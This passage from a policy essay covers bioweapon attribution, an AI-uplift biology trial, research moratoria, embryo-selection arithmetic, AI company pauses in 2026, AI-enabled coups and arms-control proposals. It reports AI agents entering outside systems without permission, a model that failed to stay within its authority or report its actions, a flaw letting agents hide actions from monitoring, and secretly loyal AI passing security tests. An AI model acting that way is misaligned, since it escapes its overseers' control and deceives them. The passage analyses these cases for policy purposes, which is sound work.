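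This ambiguity may prevent some attacks, but it also means a disease could start a nuclear war. Chyba notes that the victim might blame a state for reasons other than scientific evidence, such as a crisis already under way. It might also blame the wrong state, or mistake a natural outbreak for an attack. Governments have already made such accusations casually. Chinese officials suggested that Covid had leaked from an American army laboratory, and Russia claimed in 2022 that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine planned to spread disease through migrating birds. Biberman fears that repeated false alarms will make governments slower to take a real one seriously. In a crisis, however, a government that has accused its rival for years may find the next accusation easy to believe.

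Better defences would reduce the need to identify the attacker, because deterrence matters less when an attack is likely to fail. Biberman doubts that defenders can keep up with so many possible weapons, and she considers quick, reliable detection a distant goal. Her objection is stronger against vaccines and drugs that each work on one disease than against the air filtration that Buterin recommends, which removes many kinds of airborne germs, including unidentified ones.

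### How much AI helps a novice

Nuclear retaliation is of little use against a small group that has no territory and may not care whether it survives. The difficulty of making and using biological weapons has mostly protected the world from such groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks failed before it turned to nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI could weaken this protection if it gave beginners the help they would otherwise need from an experienced biologist.

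*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology work in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

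Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI hindered people. At growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, although this could have been chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

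Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn hands-on laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. The models also often gave wrong answers in a DNA assembly task, and beginners may not know enough to spot the errors. If so, AI may help a small group with one competent scientist much more than a group with none.

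The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers had expected many more people to succeed. Experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

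The conditions were also unrealistic. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so a real attempt would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, which dated from the summer of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people have become more used to working with them. The result is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not turn beginners into virologists in 2025, but it should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

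### Three attempts to stop research

The main alternative to better defences is to avoid creating the most dangerous organisms. Biologists and governments have tried this in three areas since the 1970s.

| Research | What stopped | Who agreed | What ended the pause or keeps it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some experiments that join DNA from different organisms | Scientists, voluntarily | A conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the pause with safety rules |
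| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | New federal funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The US government, which asked private funders to join | The government resumed funding after it set up a special review |
| Gain-of-function research, since May 2025 | Federal funding for work that could make a much wider range of organisms more dangerous | The US government | An order by President Trump and a permanent policy of July 2026 |
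| Mirror life, since December 2024 | Work towards living organisms built from mirror-image molecules | Scientists, voluntarily | Continued restraint, and since 2026 an American ban on federal funding |

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They feared, among other things, that ordinary bacteria might acquire genes from tumour-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions in proportion to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976.

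The pause on some genetic engineering experiments was short and had a clear purpose, and few laboratories could yet do the work. Scientists could also benefit from it, because writing their own safety rules might spare them a stricter law. But the organisers of the Asilomar meeting left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme. The meeting aimed to prevent accidents by scientists who wanted to be careful, which is much easier than getting hostile governments to show restraint.

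**Gain-of-function research** changes an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Some of it is harmless, but the dispute is about work that could make a disease spread more easily or do more damage. Supporters say this work helps scientists identify which natural viruses to watch and develop vaccines. Critics think an accident could start the pandemic the research is meant to prevent. Experiments in 2011 that made bird flu spread between ferrets started the dispute, and accidents at American government laboratories in 2014 made it urgent. The government stopped new funding that October, but exempted several projects. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews of risky proposals, though the scientific argument remained unsettled.

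President Trump's May 2025 order applied to far more research, and agencies had trouble deciding what it covered. That July, NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research objected that some of these experiments involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set permanent rules a year later. It prohibits federal funding for research that makes an organism more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that might fall under the ban can still receive funding after an independent review. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work may lose federal funding for up to five years. The suspension that began in 2025 continues until the new review system is working and agencies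 have issued detailed guidance, which the policy requires by mid-January 2027.

The rules have two large gaps. They do not bind laboratories that take no federal money, and the government says it would need a new law to stop all such research in the United States. They also mostly exempt work done entirely on computers, an exemption that matters more as AI gets better at designing biological molecules. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some specialists object that the rules go too far and could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Others support tighter control but fear the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

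**Mirror life** does not exist yet, but scientists might eventually build it. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and nature almost always uses the same one. Mirror bacteria would be made entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might not control them. They thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

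Some of those who signed had previously hoped to create mirror cells themselves. At further meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, scientists discussed where to draw the line. The American policy of 2026 then included creating mirror organisms among the research it prohibits. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed this as what many of the scientists had wanted. Researchers give up little by holding back, because they can still make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without making anything alive. The pause has few opponents because no company or army depends on mirror bacteria. It has not yet faced a serious test, since nobody is close to being able to break it.

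### Whether small groups give rivals a common interest

The United States and China would both suffer if a small group released a contagious disease, and neither can protect itself alone. At least 69 maximum-security biological laboratories are open, under construction or planned around the world, according to a count that Biberman cites. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 50%. A country that closed ten of them would reduce this only to about 45%. Countries therefore cannot make themselves much safer by restraining only their own scientists.

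A country also loses less by holding back in synthetic biology than in AI. A state that slows its AI development may give up economic and military power, while one that refuses to make a disease more contagious gives up some scientific knowledge but hardly any power it could safely use. The United States shared information about nuclear locks with the Soviet Union for a similar reason.

The risk of nuclear escalation strengthens rival states' common interest in preventing bioterrorism. If terrorists released an engineered disease during a crisis, the victim might blame a rival state and retaliate against it. Each nuclear power therefore has a reason to stop attacks by groups it does not control, even attacks aimed only at its rival. It also has a reason to help trace an outbreak honestly, because good evidence could prove its innocence.

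Even NSCEB, which wants the United States to outpace China, recommends working with the Chinese on safety and security standards "where prudent". But it accuses China of withholding information and samples at the start of the Covid pandemic. The American policy of 2026 also bans federal funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern. The ban may prevent the United States from paying for dangerous work abroad, but it cuts off some of the contacts through which scientists learn what their foreign colleagues are doing.

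Biberman wants a much stronger Biological Weapons Convention with formal checks on whether states obey it. But if weapons programmes are nearly impossible to detect, as she argues, inspectors will struggle to find them too. A government might also sincerely want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists while secretly developing its own.

Rivals are more likely to agree on measures that do not require them to trust each other's armies. Both could require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders, and they could share early warnings of unusual outbreaks. A joint ban on mirror organisms would be easier still, because neither country has a programme to give up. Limits on gain-of-function research would be harder to agree on, since each government may think it needs the work to prepare for natural diseases or for an attack by the other.

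## How much genetic enhancement could change, and how soon

Genetic enhancement would affect the balance of power much more slowly than an engineered disease, because most of the people it would change haven't been born yet. The debate over how it could affect national power is mostly about intelligence, which researchers usually measure by IQ, a test score with an average of 100. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

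### What clinics offer and what is still conjecture

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory, can already choose among their embryos based on the embryos' genes. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a company reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. One such company, Orchid Health, screens for higher risks of psychiatric disorders and obesity, among other things, and another, Heliospect Genomics, has offered to screen for intelligence, according to Bill Drexel's *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* in The New Atlantis.

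| Method | What it changes | Where it stands | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Which of a couple's embryos becomes a child | Companies sell it | Few embryos and weak predictions |
| Iterated embryo selection | Many generations of embryos, bred in a laboratory | Conjecture, though scientists have bred healthy mice from laboratory-made eggs and sperm | Making reliable human eggs and sperm from stem cells |
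| Heritable editing | An embryo's DNA, which its descendants inherit | Research, apart from one notorious experiment in China | Accidental changes, and not knowing which variants to edit |
| Editing in adults | Some of a living person's cells | Doctors treat a few diseases this way, but its use to raise intelligence is conjecture | Reaching and changing an adult brain |

Iterated selection would repeat embryo selection over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. Laboratories would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next set of embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post, quotes an estimate that the eggs and sperm might mature within six months, so ten rounds could take about five years. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need many donors, so the resulting children would be less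 closely related to the parents who raised them, which might put many parents off.

Embryo selection can rely on a polygenic score, which can predict a trait from variants that tend to accompany the causal ones. Editing has to change the causal variants themselves, and scientists often don't know which those are. Each edit would also add very little to intelligence, so a large gain would require many safe edits in the same embryo.

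### Shulman and Bostrom's calculation

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much parents could gain by choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. The formula is

expected gain = expected best of n draws × spread of the predicted trait among siblings.

The spread is a standard deviation, and the expected best is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws falls on average, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. With a spread of 7.5 IQ points, the gain over a randomly chosen embryo is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

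The figure of 7.5 assumes very good predictions. Siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, and a predictor captures only part of this variation. The standard deviation of the predictions is 10 points times the correlation between predicted and actual IQ among siblings. Reaching 7.5 points therefore requires a correlation of 0.75, while a more modest correlation of 0.2 gives only 2 points.

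| Embryos to choose from | Expected best of n | Gain with a spread of 7.5 | Gain with a spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 5.0 points |

Published estimates are close to the figures in the last column. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. In 2019, the geneticist Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated about 2.5 points. Real patients would gain less, because they typically have about five embryos and the best one may not survive freezing or lead to a birth. When Branwen allowed for such losses in two groups of patients, the estimates fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points.

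Sellers have been more optimistic. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect claimed a gain of more than six points. With ten embryos, this would require a correlation among siblings of about 0.4. Predictors have improved since 2016, so this is not impossible, but buyers need tests on siblings. Tests on unrelated people can mislead them because a score may partly reflect the homes people grew up in, which differ much less between siblings than between families. The geneticist Sasha Gusev points out in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that scores for cognitive traits often predict much less well within families. Embryos also differ less when their parents are genetically similar, so there is less to select from. An opinion article in Live Science (2026) adds that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before companies can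 sell it, and that little compels American companies to disclose the studies behind their claims.

Iterated selection could give much larger gains. Five rounds that each added 11.5 points would add 57.5 in total, but in practice the gains would shrink as the useful genetic variation ran out. The scores might also become unreliable, because researchers derive them from ordinary people and would be applying them to combinations of genes that have never existed.

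### Why national power would change slowly

Suppose a country with 4 million births a year starts a programme that 10% of parents use and that adds 3 IQ points to each child. The first of these children reach working age after 20 years. After 30 years, they make up about 4 million of the country's 180 million working-age adults, and the average IQ of the whole group is about 0.07 points higher. Even if every parent took part and each child gained 11.5 points, the average would be only about 2.6 points higher after 30 years. During much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores in many countries rose by about 3 points a decade without genetic selection.

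Even 10% uptake may be too optimistic, since Branwen doubts that American use would rise much above that while it requires IVF. But attitudes could change. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, polls found that 13% to 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence, but approval of IVF had also been low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978. In a later American survey, reported in Slashdot's *Americans Are Ready To Test Embryos For Future College Chances, Survey Shows*, about 40% said they would be more likely than not to use such a test if they were already having free IVF.

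In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They still thought governments might take an interest, because people's abilities help determine economic success and scientific progress. In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom suggested that some countries might pay citizens to use genetic selection, and that once the results began to show, other countries would fear becoming "cognitive backwaters" that lost out economically, scientifically and militarily.

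This fear makes more sense for the number of exceptional scientists than for the average worker, because small improvements to a minority can matter more at the top than the national average suggests. On the usual bell curve, about 5,400 of the 4 million children born each year would have an IQ above 145. If 400,000 of them gained 3 points, there would be about 480 more, an increase of 9%. If they gained 11.5 points, there would be about 4,600 more, an increase of 85%. However, a high test score doesn't make someone a great scientist.

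Rivals would still have time to copy the programme, and could later recruit the enhanced children once they grew up. A lead in AI could change hands several times before the first of these children finished primary school. Preventive war of the kind Fearon describes is also much less likely when the shift in power takes decades. The main exception would be a government that secretly produced large numbers of children by iterated selection, but it would still have to hide them and their schools for years.

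### Claims about enhanced soldiers

In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that China had experimented on members of its army to try to create soldiers with biologically enhanced abilities. He gave no public evidence. Drexel also refers to China's interest in genetically enhanced soldiers, but his evidence is about something else.

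BGI, a large Chinese genomics company with state support, once looked for the genetic basis of IQ, and a Reuters investigation found that it had developed a prenatal test with the Chinese army. China's 2021 five-year plan aimed to "improve the quality of the birth population". Chinese scientists also inserted a human gene linked to brain development into macaque monkeys, and claimed that the surviving monkeys had better cognitive performance. These examples are good evidence that Chinese institutions are interested in genetics and willing to do experiments that many Western scientists would reject. They do not show that the army is enhancing soldiers, since a prenatal test for disorders can't make anyone stronger or cleverer.

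A secret programme is possible, but an army would have little reason to start with embryos. A child selected in 2026 could not enlist until 2044, and nobody knows what skills armies will need by then. Editing adults would be faster, and a gene therapy that increased red blood cells might improve their endurance. But drugs can already do this, and an army can stop giving soldiers a drug if it harms them. The public claims are therefore a weak reason for the United States to start a programme of its own.

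### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

Some people who want to halt AI see enhancing human intelligence as the alternative. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI safety and now promotes what he calls reprogenetics, makes the case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, as hoping governments will delay AGI long enough to produce much more intelligent people, who could then work out how to control it. This is an ambitious form of differential technology development that would speed up enhancement and stop AI.

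Benson-Tilsen argues that the main obstacle to controlling AGI is a shortage of good ideas, which more money will not fix. A failed attempt could kill everyone, so humanity may have only one chance. People who want AGI to be safe must therefore understand it in advance, while developers who don't care about safety can learn by trial and error. For this reason, he expects more intelligence to help safety more than it helps reckless development. Smarter people might also find better ways to enforce a ban on AGI, or cure enough diseases to weaken the case for building it.

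In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen responds to the objection that AI will arrive first. He accepts that enhancing embryos is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but nobody can be certain that it will. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe, and that enhanced people would end this danger after 50 years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe until then is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. If faster research cut the wait to 40 years, the chance would be 0.95^40, or 12.9%, which is about 5 percentage points higher. With a yearly risk of 10%, the gain is about 1 point.

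The calculation assumes that enhancement would definitely solve the problem, and it depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 20% a year, the gain from bringing the date forward by ten years drops to about a hundredth of a percentage point. If an agreement to halt AI reduced the risk to 2% a year, the gain would be about 8 points. Enhancement would therefore help much more alongside a long pause than in place of one. It also gives the pause a purpose, which Benson-Tilsen thinks it needs because a ban is unlikely to hold forever.

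Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would prefer this if it were faster, but doubts it would be without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Researchers can learn which genes affect intelligence from the huge number of people already alive, but they have no comparable data on making an adult brain work better, and each experiment could take months or years. The brain is also hard to reach, and much of its structure is fixed after childhood.

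### Would smarter people be wiser?

More intelligent people might build AGI sooner. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) called it unclear whether iterated selection would improve the odds of safe AI, because many people can work on building AGI at once, while the work of making it safe may be harder to divide. Bostrom, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, agreed that enhancement would bring machine superintelligence closer, but considered enhancement perhaps the most attractive route because more competent people would be in charge.

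Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter researchers would see the danger more clearly and that their warnings would be harder to ignore. The experience of AI companies gives some reason to doubt this. Amodei already takes the danger seriously but continues to build more capable models, partly because he fears what his rivals would do if he stopped. Greater intelligence would help people understand this competition but would not remove it.

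A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that brilliant people could still be tribal or cruel, and proposed offering free enhancement only to parents who also accepted changes meant to increase empathy. This would let whoever ran the programme decide what counts as good character. Benson-Tilsen argues instead that judgement and wisdom partly depend on hard thinking, so greater intelligence should help. If it doesn't help enough, he hopes that wide use of enhancement will produce some people who are, by chance, both wise and exceptionally intelligent. That is plausible, but those people may not be the ones in power.

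Another commenter pointed out that an inventor who opposes coercion has little say over what governments do with the invention. Inequality is also a danger, because rich families or countries could enhance their children first and then look down on everyone else. Benson-Tilsen wants liberal democracies to develop the technology first and make it cheap and widely available, with the choice left to parents. He also says the benefits to humanity must never be used to justify pressuring parents. This rule is sensible, but it would be hardest to keep when his argument is strongest, because a government that believed enhanced children were the only way to survive AI, or to keep up with a rival, would have a powerful reason to interfere with parents' choices.

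### The dispute over heritable editing

The first known gene-edited children were twin girls born in China in 2018. The scientist He Jiankui had tried to make them resistant to HIV. The official People's Daily praised the work at first, but after an international outcry the government imprisoned him. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including some of the inventors of CRISPR, the main gene-editing tool, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on creating edited children. They suggested that it last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself, following public notice and debate. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody started a pregnancy. In May 2025, three organisations that promote cell and gene therapy, including the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, asked for a ten-year international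 moratorium. They did not think editing was safe enough, and mistakes could pass to later generations.

By late 2025, the American start-up Preventive had raised about $30 million, from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, to study whether editing embryos could prevent disease safely. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also wanted to correct genes that cause disease. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos, so a company that wanted to start such a pregnancy would probably have to do it abroad.

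The medical case for editing is fairly narrow, because most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can already choose an unaffected embryo. Editing would mainly help those who have no such embryo. Reducing the risk of common diseases or raising intelligence would require many edits at once, which makes the safety problem much worse. Patients would therefore lose little from a moratorium at present, and a government that kept to one would give up almost no power for at least two decades.

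A ban on editing would not stop enhancement, because it would still allow embryo selection. Iterated selection could in principle change children far more than a few edits would. Drexel suggests an international declaration on these technologies, like the one the US State Department launched on military AI. Governments would first have to decide which uses of selection they object to. Most American parents can already choose their embryos however they like.

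## When companies hold the strategic technology

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, owned the plants that made the material for them and decided where to deploy them. By contrast, private companies build the leading AI systems, control much of the computing power and decide whether and when to release a model. A government may learn of an advance only when a company announces it, and a rival government has to guess whether a commercial product is also a military threat.

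When companies hold a strategic technology, three balances of power are affected. The first is among the companies, whose competition for customers and investors influences how fast they develop AI. The second is between each company and its own government, which can regulate it and buy from it but depends on its expertise. The third is between states, because a government can use its companies against a rival by putting their models in its armed forces or by stopping them from selling to that rival. A policy that improves one balance can worsen another. If the US government took over the leading AI companies, they would stop racing each other, but whoever ran the government would become much more powerful, and China would have more reason to fear an American bid for dominance.

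### How competition affects a pause

A company that pauses bears most of the disadvantages itself, while everyone shares the benefit of safer AI. It also cannot stop its competitors from building what it has put off. After OpenAI's summer pause, its chief scientist spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that expects others to develop the same technology has a reason to restart quickly, even when it thinks a pause was right.

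In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for this exception is that a careful company may do no good by letting a careless one overtake it. But if every company adopted the same rule and none was far ahead, none would have to pause. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

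Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work in 2026, after their AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission. Many of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research use of its most advanced models with code or internet tools | Varied by project | Limited use of code returned fairly quickly, and other work restarted case by case |
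| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training resumed with more monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs continued in the meantime |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises | Stricter rules for tests |
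| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Work resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic rescheduled it for January |

OpenAI explained the summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave the restart date of its largest run in a later post, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July, OpenAI also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

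None of these was a general halt. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, an 11-day pause uses up about 12% of the lead and a six-week delay nearly half. The company loses less if other research continues or the rival pauses too. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, so it is better evidence that a company will give up time by choice than the emergency pauses are.

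OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was a less demanding test. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Those faults would annoy paying customers as well as worry safety researchers. OpenAI released the replacement less than two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and advertised it as better and much cheaper than Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work.

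Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes unreleased models at both companies that surpass anything on sale in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control. In November, people at the companies were debating whether to keep future models private or stop training more advanced ones. Keeping a model private would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not slow the company's own research and would hide more of its progress from rival governments.

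Everyday precautions can also put a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. A company that skipped the monitoring could therefore do with 100 chips what OpenAI does with about 120. A law requiring every American company to monitor its models would remove that advantage for American companies but not for foreign ones.

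### How a small group could seize power

Competition between companies reduces the risk that a few people will control the only advanced AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use such AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate can stop a coup.

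Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A president or general could replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build secretly loyal military robots that would pass security tests and later turn on the government. A few insiders could also keep superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to themselves, and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them.

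These scenarios need AI far more capable and much more widely deployed than today's. A company with advanced software but no army would still have to persuade or deceive people who had one, or hack their systems. But a government could make the danger much greater by automating its armed forces before anyone can reliably test AI for hidden loyalties.

A single national AI project would end the race between domestic companies and might be easier to protect from foreign spies. But it would also put the most capable systems under one chain of command, with no independent developer to notice or resist an abuse. The officials in charge would pose a risk, as well as the engineers. This is a serious objection to the kind of Manhattan Project for AGI that the U.S.-China Commission recommended, even if the project succeeded and its AI did exactly what it was told.

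Having more suppliers helps prevent a coup only if no single supplier can take over. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of secretly building disloyal military systems, a country with one supplier has a 5% chance that its whole automated force is disloyal. With three suppliers, the chance that all three are disloyal falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 14%. The loyal systems would then have to be strong enough to defeat the disloyal ones. More developers also mean more chances of an accident, so adding suppliers to prevent a coup can raise the risk of losing control.

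Davidson and his co-authors want companies to write and enforce rules against misuse, check models for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent groups. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A national project could adopt some of these protections, for example by giving Congress and outside auditors their own access to its models. It would have to adopt them from the start, because people who already had exclusive access would have little reason to give it up.

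### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Other countries cannot easily separate American AI companies from the American state. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that it had put its Claude model in a top-secret computing environment to help the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons assess risks. A foreign government would struggle to tell whether a company doing such work was also helping with weapons.

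In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look almost the same, and both countries use AI so widely that inspections would expose far more than an agreement covered. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but someone checking an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the army's plans for using it.

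AI could also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew does not need cabins or life-support systems, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship. Vaynman and Volpe point out that armies quickly turned commercial drones into weapons in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. They expect AI to cut the time for some such conversions from months to hours.

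They therefore want governments to deliberately make military systems look different. Something similar happened with rockets in the Cold War. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack but kept space launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Military AI could carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips and isolated networks, and record its reasoning in a form that inspectors could follow.

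The leading states and companies would set these rules in what Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel". Vaynman and Volpe think AI has spread too widely for one or two countries to impose rules on everyone else. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow its standards to obtain advanced military AI or security guarantees. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, works similarly. It kept sensitive technology from India until 2008.

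Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join mainly for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from companies that break the rules. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also make compliance cheaper, as customs agencies do for the Kimberley Process, which is meant to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market.

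A cartel could violate competition law, which generally forbids rival companies to fix prices or restrict output together. A technical standard for military software would be easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models, especially if governments set the standard. But high compliance costs could still shut out new companies, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that AI governance can entrench the companies already in the lead.

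Countries outside the cartel are a bigger difficulty, because excluding them works only if members have something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. This was often true of nuclear technology, but anyone can download an AI model that is only months behind the best. A country outside the cartel could put such a model in a drone without marking it. Excluding China would leave out the country whose forces the United States most wants to recognise, but including it would mean opening military AI to audits involving a rival.

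The rules would also be hard to enforce, because a system without a military mark could still be military. If a state hid 100 military systems among 100,000 civilian ones, an inspector who examined 500 at random would have only about a 39% chance of picking at least one of the hidden systems, and might not recognise it. Marks would reduce honest confusion much more reliably than deliberate cheating.

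Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would fail if cheating brought a large enough advantage. They think it could work if any secret lead were short and small, if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals, and if the rules did not expose sensitive company information. They also assume companies will keep announcing breakthroughs, which is less likely if those companies keep their best models private. Their proposal therefore suits a world where power shifts slowly. It would do little to stop a company from losing control of a civilian model.

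### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

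The accord is much easier to agree on than a cartel because American companies supervise themselves and foreign governments don't have to do anything. For the same reason, it cannot reassure China about American weapons or the United States about Chinese ones. It also lacks the threat of exclusion that is meant to hold a cartel together. A company that fell behind could relax its controls without breaking the law.

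External auditors could still be useful if companies gave them enough access. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported finding several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An auditor without the power to check repairs or stop a training run has to rely on the company's word. The government could strengthen the accord by buying AI only from companies that let auditors confirm such repairs, although this would put less pressure on companies that earn most of their money elsewhere.

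## Whether rivals would keep to a pause

A pause in AI development would last only if each government expected to do better by keeping to it than by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes two situations that rivals might be in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by cheating whatever its rival does, so a pause needs enforcement. In a trust game, a country does better by cheating only if it expects its rival to cheat, so a pause mainly needs each side to reassure the other that it will comply.

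### Two games

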